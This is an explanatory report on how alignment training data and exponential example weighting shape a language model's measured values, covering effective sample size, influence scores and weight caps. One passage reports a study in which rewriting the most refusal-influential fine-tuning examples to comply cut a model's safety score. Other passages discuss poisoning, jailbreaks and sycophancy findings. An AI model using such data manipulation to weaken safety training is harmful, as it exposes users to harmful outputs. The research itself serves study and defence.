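# How few training examples shape an aligned model's values

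## What it means for a few examples to shape a model's values

Alignment training shapes how a language model behaves, including what it refuses, when it answers that it doesn't know, and how readily it agrees with the user. It comes after the model has learned to write by predicting text, and it uses thousands to millions of examples. Those examples rarely have equal influence. Some training methods weight each example according to its score, and if the weight changes sharply enough with the score, a small share of the examples can account for most of the training's effect.

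Suppose a developer collects 10,000 responses from a model, scores each one, and trains the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. Afterwards the model refuses requests to forge a prescription. These refusals could result from nearly all of the 10,000 responses, a few dozen, or none, if the model already refused such requests before training. The number depends largely on what "result from" means, and researchers have several ways of counting that give different answers for the same data.

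### What an example is at each stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo models, while most developers keep theirs private, so researchers often use OLMo to study questions like this one. The counts below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and are mostly for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before it answers.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. OLMo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage that already included some instructions and worked reasoning. An example here is a stretch of text. The loss measures the model's error on that text and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so it is close to zero when that probability is high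 and large when it is low. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an example is a prompt together with a response for the model to imitate. OLMo 3 had 2,268,468 SFT examples, of which about 90,000, or 4%, come from collections that Ettinger and colleagues classify as safety data. The total overstates the variety because the team kept 16 worked answers to each maths prompt from one large source.

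Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. OLMo 3 had 200,000 pairs. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a number r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes those with high reward more likely. Usually the developer also adds a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of their probability under the trained model divided by their probability under the starting model. Direct preference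 optimization (DPO), which OLMo 3 uses, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT updates the model token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

The last stage is a further round of reinforcement learning, which used 104,869 prompts in OLMo 3's case. Each example is now a response the model has just written, plus its score. The score may come from another language model acting as judge or from a fixed rule that checks, say, a maths answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper built on the same family of models, defines training with such rule-based scores as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The update depends on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected for its prompt.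 Ettinger and colleagues sample a group of responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each response's score. If two responses out of eight are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero, and the team discards the group because it provides no gradient. So a developer who has scored 10,000 responses may have trained on noticeably fewer.

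### What "values" means here

In this report, a model's values are measurable tendencies, such as how often it refuses, abstains, flatters or leans to one political side. Measuring them doesn't show whether the model has inner convictions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a value more precisely as the hidden position behind a model's answers to questions that call for judgement, and they estimate it from those answers. They drew five responses to each of 550 such questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They then averaged these estimates, so a model's value on immigration, for example, is three probabilities.

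Fine-tuning can shift a model's stance on immigration even when the dataset was not designed to teach one. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, barely changed its probability of taking a neutral stance but raised its probability of taking a supportive one by 0.15.

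Other tendencies need other tests, and a single tendency can be tested in several ways. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with the user, in three open models. One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, another counts how often it echoes the user's stated opinions, and a third measures how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. SmolLM3's final scores were 42.6%, 91.7% and 74.5%. Between pretraining and release, its first score fell by 23 percentage points and its second rose by 20, so whether training made SmolLM3 more sycophantic depends on the test.

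Which training stage appears responsible may also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues found that, on every test and for every model, the SFT version had at least 92% of the preference-trained version's sycophancy score. For OLMo 3 7B, preference training added two to four points. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubles at that stage. The two results need not conflict, since the studies count different things as flattery, but neither is safe to quote without naming its test. Bhatia and colleagues' findings on political and moral stances are closer to the first result. SFT mostly set these stances, and ordinary preference data changed them little because the better and worse responses in a pair tended to express the same values. When the team built pairs with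 a clear difference in values, preference training did shift the model's stances.

Each of these measures misses something, and some things may escape all of them. Questionnaires are the weakest. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers on a standard values questionnaire with their choices in concrete scenarios and found only a weak match, though human participants did no better. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent coherence of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked. A refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't measure how a model handles harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

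### Weight, influence and removal

The simplest way to count the examples that shape a model's values is by training weight, the factor by which training multiplies an example's loss or gradient. The developer knows each weight exactly because the training rule sets it. If 100 of 10,000 responses carry most of the total weight, the dataset is in one sense much smaller than it looks, and the effective sample size measures how much smaller.

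An influence score instead describes how a measured behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Researchers estimate it from gradients, without retraining the model. The third measure is the effect of removal, which researchers find by retraining the model without the example and observing what it does. Since losing any data can change a model somewhat, a proper removal test compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random examples.

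An invented example shows how these can disagree. A model starts out complying with every request. After training, its refusal rate for one kind of request is R/(R + 1), where R is the total weight of the refusals in the data for that kind of request. Unlike real models, it doesn't carry lessons from one kind of request to another. Among the 10,000 responses, 100 refuse to forge a prescription. One of these scored so well that it has a weight of 50, and the other 99 each have a weight of 1. R is therefore 149, and the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Requests for a stranger's home address are rarer, and the data contain only one refusal of them, with a weight of 1, so the model refuses them half the time.

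| Example deleted | Training weight | Change in refusal rate that influence predicts | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heaviest prescription refusal | 50 | −0.2 points | −0.3 points |
| The only home-address refusal | 1 | −25 points | −50 points |

The heavy example holds a third of the weight on its topic, but deleting it changes almost nothing because 99 other examples teach the same thing. No other example can replace the light one. Influence ranks the two correctly but gives only half the effect of deleting the light one, because it treats the curve R/(R + 1) as a straight line. The curve's slope is 1/(R + 1)², which is 1/4 when R is 1, so influence estimates a drop of 1/4 when the actual drop is 1/2.

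Removing examples one at a time can also understate their combined effect. With a second copy of the home-address refusal in the training data, the model refuses two thirds of the time. Deleting either copy lowers the refusal rate by 17 percentage points, but deleting both lowers it by 67. The two individual effects add up to 34 points, about half the effect of the pair.

Real models show the same disagreements, though the numbers are less tidy. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters. A few training sequences scored far higher than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many sequences. They also warn that such scores have matched the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*,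 Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked examples for seven behaviours of an OLMo 3 model. Only refusal clearly changed more than it did when examples were removed at random.

Training examples ranked as highly influential can affect a model's behavior even when deleting them makes little difference. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence on refusal in OLMo 2 7B and retrained the model without them. Its score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where higher means safer, fell from 0.841 to 0.825. Deleting random examples lowered it slightly more, to 0.806. They then kept the same prompts but rewrote the responses so that they complied. The score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples. The advantage over random selection varies with the test. On a set of jailbreak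 prompts, which disguise requests to get past a model's refusals, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as far as rewriting the selected ones (0.346 against 0.334).

### Value robustness

Value robustness is the degree to which a measured, value-laden behaviour survives small changes to the training data. A stricter version follows a definition that *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies to leaderboards. Given a share α of the data and a tolerance δ, a behaviour is robust at level α if deleting up to that share, whichever examples are chosen, never moves the measurement by more than δ. In the invented case, refusing to hand out home addresses is not robust to deleting one example in 10,000, while bringing prescription refusals below 90% would take deleting 92 examples.

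Huang and colleagues tested the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. The site computes its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that trains reward models, so the result is suggestive for alignment, but no more than that. Rankings flip easily when two contestants are nearly tied, and a refusal rate of 99% is far from a tie between refusing and complying. Refitting a leaderboard also takes little compute (their whole check took under three minutes on a laptop), whereas every check on a language model's values requires another training run. The definition covers only deletion, however. Luo and colleagues' model was robust to losing 2.5% of its examples but fragile when the content of those same examples was changed, which is what matters for poisoning,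 the deliberate planting or altering of training examples.

Knowing how many examples a behaviour rests on helps developers decide how to correct it. People can read 300 examples but not half the training data, so a behaviour that rests on that much data needs a different remedy. Training can also produce unwanted behaviour without an attack. Ai2 describes preference training that improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this change to its source. In one pattern that Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* examines, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after preference training if the request included a formatting instruction.

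Sometimes a model's habit comes from a scoring rule rather than from particular examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Responses with the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and the habit then spread to responses without the setting. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 also had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

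## How exponential weighting shrinks the effective sample

A scoring rule concentrates training most sharply when an example's weight grows exponentially with its score. Each extra point of score then multiplies the weight by the same factor, so a handful of unusually good responses can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The exponential follows from the standard aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while penalizing KL divergence from the starting model.

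### Where the exponential comes from

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, p(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and r(y) its reward. The developer wants the p that maximises

average reward under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Both terms are sums over all possible responses:

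Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression under p(y) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible p is p* itself. The ideal trained model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

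Suppose the starting model refuses to forge a prescription 10% of the time, and refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(1/β). The ideal model refuses 15% of the time at β = 2, 45% at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.25. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty (β = 0), the best model writes only the top-scoring response, or the few that tie for first place, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

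Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. The target is therefore the same whether the developer uses rewards or advantages, but the two are no longer interchangeable once many prompts share one model.

### From the target to weighted training

Nobody can compute p* directly, since Z is a sum over every text the model could write. But the developer can draw responses from the starting model and weight them so that they stand in for draws from p*. To fit a model q to the target, minimise KL(p*, q). The only part of it that depends on q is

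−(1/Z) Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) log q(y)

A sum weighted by p₀ is just an average over responses that the starting model writes. With n sampled responses, the developer minimises the sum of exp(r/β) × (−log q(y)), which is the ordinary SFT loss with a training weight on each response. (The divergence now has p* in first place, whereas the original objective had it in second. A flexible enough model ends up at p* either way, but a limited one may settle on a different compromise.)

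Robotics researchers used exponential weighting well before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path without a physical model of the arm. They started from a framework by Dayan and Hinton that treats rewards as probabilities. This requires positive rewards, and an exponential makes any reward positive. In each round, the arm tries some movements, each movement gets a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and a weighted regression fits the controller to the recorded movements. Peters and Schaal also reset the temperature each round to the weighted average cost, which made learning about four times faster in a one-dimensional test.

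Reward-weighted regression can concentrate training on easy prompts, where every response scores high. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt score 9 and 10, and the two responses to a hard prompt score 0 and 1. At β = 1, the better answer to the easy prompt gets e⁹, or about 8,100, times the weight of the better answer to the hard one, although each beats its alternative by a single point. Nearly all the training then goes to the easy prompt. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reward with the advantage, so that weight = exp(advantage/β). In the example, both better answers score 0.5 above their prompt's average, so each has an advantage of 0.5 and a weight of 1.65.

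On a simulated four-legged body called Ant, reward-weighted regression reached an average return of 181, while the advantage-weighted version reached 5,067. Some of that gap arose because Peng and colleagues also reused data from earlier rounds. When they removed only the baseline (the expected score that the advantage subtracts), performance still dropped noticeably.

Using advantages still doesn't give all prompts equal weight. The derivation drops the factor 1/Z, which is harmless for one prompt but not when many prompts share a model. In the previous section's group of eight responses, two were correct with an advantage of 0.75 and six were wrong with an advantage of −0.25. At β = 0.25, their average weight is 5.3, compared with 1 for eight responses with identical scores. Prompts on which the model's answers vary a lot in quality therefore influence training more than prompts on which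 the answers are similar in quality.

Those identical responses still receive some weight, because an exponential weight is always positive. Weighted regression therefore imitates every response in the data, including the bad ones, and relies on the good ones to outweigh them. The reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 instead discards the identical responses and makes responses with negative advantages less likely.

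### A version for language models

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, brought the method to language models. Their objective has two KL penalties. One keeps the model near a fixed starting model, and the other keeps it near the current version, which wrote the responses. If the penalties have strengths a and b, the same algebra as before gives a target proportional to

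p_start(y)^(a/β) × p_current(y)^(b/β) × exp(advantage/β), with β = a + b

The two strengths add up to the temperature, β. Because the responses come from the current model, each one's training weight is exp(advantage/β) times (p_start/p_current)^(a/β). The second factor discounts responses that the starting model would rarely have written. These ratios can become uneven on their own.

In the main experiments, Qwen2-7B, the model being trained, wrote four responses to each prompt, and the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored them. The algorithm subtracted the average of the four scores from each score to get the advantages, rescaled these across the batch so that their spread was 1, computed the weights and took a weighted SFT step. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's responses with a reference. The trained model won 98.3% of comparisons on summarising Reddit posts, 92.7% on helpfulness and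 85.8% on harmlessness.

As a baseline, He and colleagues also trained a model on only the best of each four responses. Exponential weighting approaches this as the temperature approaches zero and each prompt's weight collapses onto its best response. The model's win rates on the three tasks were 98.1%, 88.3% and 84.4%. Discarding three in four responses lowered the win rate by about four points on helpfulness and very little on the other two tasks. It also made the summaries much longer (409 characters against 250), so the discarded responses and the KL penalties may have had effects that the win rates don't measure.

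He and colleagues set β to 0.05, while their advantages had a spread of 1. Without a cap on the weights, a response with an advantage 1 above average would have received e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight of an average response.

### The effective sample size

To say how much smaller a weighted dataset is than it looks, researchers borrow a formula from importance sampling, a technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. For weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective sample size is

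ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose each example provides a noisy measurement of the same quantity, with independent errors of variance v. The weighted average of the measurements has variance v × Σw²/(Σw)², and a plain average of m measurements has variance v/m. These are equal when m = (Σw)²/Σw², which is the effective sample size (ESS). The weighted average of a set with an ESS of 50 is therefore as noisy as a plain average of 50 examples.

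If k examples share the weight equally and the rest have none, ESS equals k, so it is n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single example holds all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change ESS. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) uses the equivalent form n/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

Consider ten responses, of which eight have an advantage of 0, one has 1 and one has 2.

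| Temperature β | Weights for advantages 0, 1 and 2 | Share held by the top response | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1.6, 2.7 | 22% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1, 2.7, 7.4 | 41% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1, 7.4, 54.6 | 78% | 1.6 |

The scores are the same in every row, but lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 reduces the effective sample size from more than eight examples to fewer than two.

Other formulas besides ESS also turn weights into a count. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists 1 divided by the largest share, which gives 4.5, 2.5 and 1.3 for the three rows. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) proposes n divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights, which gives 9.3, 6.9 and 2.5. Both counts fall from the first row to the third, but they differ by a factor of about two or more, so an effective sample size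 is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

The usual formula is also only a rule of thumb. ESS originally meant the number of independent draws from the target that would estimate a given average equally well, as *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) explains. That number depends on which average the researcher wants, whereas the formula uses only the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) re-examined the derivation, part of which appears in a 1992 paper by Kong, in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. They conclude that it needs so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation. The short argument above treats the weights as unrelated to what the examples measure. This assumption is especially doubtful in alignment training, where a response gets a high weight because of what it contains.

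### Ten thousand responses

Suppose a larger dataset has 10,000 responses whose advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The effective sample size then depends only on s = σ/β, the ratio of that standard deviation to the temperature β.

A response z spreads above the mean has a weight of exp(sz). For a normal distribution, the average of exp(kz) is exp(k²/2). The average weight is therefore exp(s²/2), and the average squared weight is exp(2s²). Putting these into the formula gives

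ESS/n = exp(s²) / exp(2s²) = exp(−s²) = exp(−σ²/β²)

For 10,000 responses, the effective sample size is about 3,680 at s = 1, 183 at s = 2, and 1 at s = 3.

The last figure is unreliable. Weighting a bell curve by exp(sz) moves it up by s spreads without changing its shape, so half the total weight belongs to responses more than s spreads above the mean. Squaring the weights doubles the exponent and moves the curve up by 2s spreads. At s = 3, half the average squared weight comes from responses more than six spreads above the mean. Only about one response in a billion is that high, so a sample of 10,000 almost certainly doesn't contain one.

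| σ/β | Responses in the sample beyond s spreads (half the weight) | Responses beyond 2s spreads (half the squared weight) | n × exp(−s²) | n × exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 228 | 3,679 | 6,065 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.3 | 183 | 1,353 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.00001 | 1.2 | 111 |

The formula n × exp(−s²) thus describes an average over all possible samples, and at s = 3 that average depends on samples so rare that nobody will ever draw them. A developer who computes (Σw)²/Σw² from the actual weights will typically get about 40, with roughly 12% of the total weight on one response. Even at s = 2, the ESS of an actual sample is usually above the formula's 183, because only about a quarter of samples contain a response beyond four spreads.

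The last column instead divides the sample size by the exponential of the KL divergence between the weighted and original distributions. Weighting moves the distribution up by s spreads, which gives a divergence of s²/2. This divergence depends on the logarithm of the weights and comes mostly from responses around s spreads above the mean. At s = 3, the sample contains 13 responses beyond that point, and the effective sample size is 10,000 / exp(4.5), or about 111.

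### How many samples the target requires

A theorem in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) justifies using exp(KL) in this way. It shows that estimating averages under a target distribution from samples of another distribution takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. The estimate is close to the truth with high probability when the sample is much larger than this, but it can fail even for the constant 1 when the sample is much smaller. In that case, the average weight in the sample is very probably below its true value of 1, because the sample is missing the responses that make up most of the target.

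The theorem requires the logarithm of the weight to stay close to its average when the responses come from the target. If it typically differs from that average by d, the required number of responses lies somewhere between exp(KL − d) and exp(KL + d). For the normal example d equals s, so at s = 3 the range is about 4 to about 1,800, and 90 is only its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The theorem also bounds the average error when estimating, say, the target's refusal rate. With 10,000 responses, the bound is 0.12 times the typical size of the measured quantity at s = 1, 0.54 times at s = 2 and 1.24 times at s = 3, which is too large to guarantee anything. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best possible bounds, so the true errors may be much smaller. The count of 111 is still better than the count of 1, but it is not precise.

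Suppose a researcher has records that each list 100 tosses of a fair coin, and wants to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The required sample size is about 2.8 million records if it is based on variance, as ESS is, and about 3,700 if it is based on exp(KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the variance-based number can be far larger than necessary in cases like this.

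Sanz-Alonso partly defends the variance-based number. When the average squared weight is finite, as it is for normal advantages, the variance-based number gives the sharper requirement. It applies to a narrower class of quantities than the KL-based number, but that class still includes the average weight under the target itself. A developer who cares only about a refusal rate, which can't exceed 1, doesn't need to meet the variance-based requirement. The same paper unintentionally shows how hard the squared weights are to measure. For a normal distribution shifted up by three standard deviations, its KL-based bound is about 50 samples. Its variance-based bound is about 6,700, but Sanz-Alonso estimated it by simulation and reported roughly 1,000. Even the simulation's 100 million draws probably included none beyond six standard deviations.

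For a sample of 10,000, exp(s²/2) reaches the sample size at s = 4.3. At lower temperatures, where s is larger, the target consists mostly of responses better than any the developer has collected, and no weighting of the existing ones can reproduce it. He and colleagues worked at s = 20. If their advantages were normal, exp(KL) would be e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. Scores from a language model judge have a maximum, so the real figure must be far smaller, but training at such a low temperature is better understood as selecting good responses than as approximating p*.

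A developer doesn't know the true KL divergence and has only the weights in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against checking the sample by using those weights to estimate the variance or the KL divergence, since both estimates depend on responses that may be missing. In the coin example, the estimated error stayed fairly small from the first samples onwards while the actual error was large. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. For the 10,000 responses, the largest share is typically 0.3% at s = 1, 3% at s = 2 and 12% at s = 3, so only the sample at s = 1 would pass.

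They also give a case in which their own check fails. A model writes a million different responses equally often, and the target puts half its probability on one of them. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing that response. All the weights in the sample are then equal, the largest share is 0.01%, and the ESS is the maximum 10,000, although half the target's probability is missing from the sample. A high ESS shows that the sampled weights are even, but it can't be used to detect a rare, excellent response that the model didn't write in that sample.

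### What the count leaves out

ESS is calculated only from the weights, so it would be the same whether the top response in the ten-example table were a refusal, a poem or instructions for making nerve gas. Someone has to read the heavily weighted examples to learn which values they teach.

ESS also ignores redundancy, so it can err in either direction. The 100 prescription refusals in the previous section's invented dataset have an ESS of only 8.5, which suggests the behaviour is fragile, yet deleting the most heavily weighted one barely changes the refusal rate. A hundred equally weighted copies of one response have an ESS of 100, even though they contain only one lesson.

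How far an example moves the model depends on its gradient as well as its weight. Training multiplies the two, and the gradient is small when the model already does what the example shows. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of refusal, the push from one refusal is its weight times (1 − the current refusal rate). A refusal with a weight of 50 on a topic where the model already refuses 99% of the time gives a push of 0.5. A refusal with a weight of 1 on a topic where the model refuses 10% of the time gives a push of 0.9. Gradients can also cancel out. When the model refuses half the time, a refusal and a compliance with equal weights push in opposite directions and have no net effect, but the effective sample size still counts them as two examples.

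Weighting makes no difference to the final model when the data has only one recorded action for each situation. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that advantage-weighted regression then converges to a model that copies the recorded action every time, however good or bad it was. If a prompt has only one response, the loss is lowest when that response has a probability of 1, and multiplying the loss by 50 or by 0.02 doesn't move the minimum. The paper confirms the problem in a small bit-flipping game, where advantage-weighted regression began to deteriorate at 8 bits. At 20 to 30 bits, where a starting situation is very unlikely to recur, it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. The paper's own method, which compares several actions in each situation, still performed well at 30 bits.

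Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that weighting can still matter for language models when each prompt has only one response, as in many fine-tuning datasets. When they sampled one response per prompt, performance stayed close to the best they measured. The proof that seems to rule this out assumes that the model treats even slightly different prompts as separate and trains until nothing changes. But what a language model learns from one prompt also affects its responses to similar ones, and fine-tuning usually stops early, so a heavily weighted example can still have more influence than a lightly weighted one on a neighbouring prompt. The size of this effect depends on the model and the length of training, so it can't be determined from the example weights alone.

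Finally, a low ESS may be acceptable if the weighting improves the result. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* uses a set of sample texts to guide how a language model's parameters are stored with fewer bits. Giving more weight to the positions where errors do the most damage improved one model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 0.9 to 2.0 points over most of the range tested, even as the ESS fell to 31% of the full set. But very uneven weights made the result worse in *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), which uses exponential weights to decide how much text from each source goes into training a small model to resemble another. The sources' scores differed by at most 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the highest-scoring source got 6 times the weighting factor of the lowest, and a model trained from scratch ended closer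 to its target than with the original mixture (a KL divergence of 3.42 bits per byte against 4.93). At a temperature of 0.1, it got 66 million times the factor, and the model ended further away than with the original mixture, at 7.31.

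## Choosing the temperature and capping the weights

A developer who trains on exponential weights can control how concentrated they become in several ways. The developer can set the temperature β by hand or solve for it from a limit on KL divergence. Other options are to cap the weights, rescale the advantages, or change how often each example appears instead of how much it counts. Each choice involves a tradeoff between staying close to the best-scoring responses and learning from more examples.

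### Setting β

Setting β by hand is simplest, but the right value depends on the spread of the advantages, σ, because the concentration of the weights depends on σ/β. Suppose a developer switches to a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely and leaves β unchanged. If σ/β was 1, it is now 2, and the ESS of the previous section's 10,000 responses falls from about 3,680 to 183. The spread can also drift during a single run. In extreme cases, a weight can be too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers, as happens with an advantage of 4.5 at He and colleagues' β of 0.05.

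Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, fix the distance instead of its price. The developer chooses ε, the largest KL divergence that the new policy (the rule for choosing actions) may have from the data, and the algorithm finds the matching temperature. For a given set of advantages, it minimises

g(β) = βε + β log(average of exp(advantage/β))

For normally distributed advantages with mean zero, the logarithm equals σ²/(2β²), so the minimum is at β = σ/√(2ε). A limit of ε = 0.5 gives σ/β = 1 and a limit of ε = 2 gives σ/β = 2, whatever the units of the score. The full method also fits the baseline by minimising the same function.

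Since n × exp(−KL) is one measure of the effective sample size, a limit of ε also keeps that size at n × exp(−ε) or more. The divergence from equal weights is largest when a single response gets all the weight, where it equals log n. This maximum is 9.2 for 10,000 responses and 2.8 for 16. A limit above the maximum has no effect, and β falls to zero. This fits the warning by Peters and colleagues that ε depends on the number of samples and that very large values "can destroy the policy".

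A KL limit can't add good examples that are missing from the data. When Peters and colleagues used their method to choose strokes in simulated robot table tennis, a starting policy that succeeded about 24% of the time could get stuck at a success rate of about 39%. A better starting policy reached up to 59%.

A developer can also set a minimum ESS and solve for β. The Bayesian sampling method in *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) picks each new temperature this way. An ESS of at least 2,000 from the 10,000 responses would require σ/β to be at most 1.27.

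### Capping the largest weight

A cap limits how much any one response can weigh, including a poisoned one, without changing β. Peng and colleagues' implementation of advantage-weighted regression caps weights at 20. For the 10,000 responses at σ/β = 2, where a response with an average score has a weight of 1, this cap applies to those scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 670 responses, the top 7%, therefore get a weight of 20, and the ESS rises from about 183 to about 2,900.

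The drawback is that training no longer distinguishes among those 670 responses. The best one, whose uncapped weight would be around 2,200, counts the same as one that barely reaches 20. The average advantage of the weighted data falls from 2 to 1.26 standard deviations above the mean. Raising β until the ESS reached the same 2,900 would lower that average further, to 1.11, so the cap is the better way to reach that ESS in this example.

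Once a cap is in place, lowering β eventually makes training less selective.

| σ/β | Responses at the cap | ESS with the cap | Average advantage of the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,970 | 0.98σ |
| 2 | 7% | 2,890 | 1.26σ |
| 3 | 16% | 3,310 | 1.17σ |
| 20 | 44% | 4,700 | 0.86σ |

In the last row, training amounts to imitating the better 44% of responses with nearly equal weights. The ESS looks acceptable even though β is far too low for the cap.

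### Normalising within a batch

Rescaling the advantages before exponentiating them makes the effect of β more consistent across tasks. He and colleagues rescaled each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which fixes σ/β but doesn't bound the outliers. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies to favour the better parts of their demonstrations, and rescales each batch so that its advantages range from 0 to 1. At its temperature of 1/3, every weight lies between 1 and e³, or about 20.

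Tang and colleagues prove that when the largest of n weights is at most R times the smallest, the ESS is at least 4nR/(1+R)². Only the ratios between weights matter, so let them range from 1 to R. With the other weights fixed, the ESS is always lowest when a weight sits at one end of that range, so the worst case contains only 1s and Rs. If a fraction p of the weights equals R,

ESS/n = (1 + p(R − 1))² / (1 + p(R² − 1))

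The ESS is lowest at p = 1/(R + 1), where the two groups have the same total weight. In a batch of 256 with R = e³, about 12 examples then have as much total weight as the other 244, and the ESS is 46. Most real batches should have a much higher ESS. A batch of 256 normally distributed advantages typically spans about 5.6 standard deviations, so σ/β is about 0.5 and the ESS is around 190.

A floor for each batch doesn't guarantee one for the whole dataset unless every example appears equally often. If the same 256 examples filled every batch, each batch would satisfy the floor while the rest of the dataset had no effect. An example's weight also depends on the other examples in its batch. A mediocre response gets a weight of 20 if the other 255 are even slightly worse.

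On four simulated tasks for a robot hand, Tang and colleagues report a success rate of 62.2% with their weights and 55.9% with equal weights. When they shuffled the advantages among the examples, so that the weights were just as uneven but went to the wrong examples, the success rate was 55.3%. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations and weighting them equally gave 60.2%, so this crude selection achieved most of the gain.

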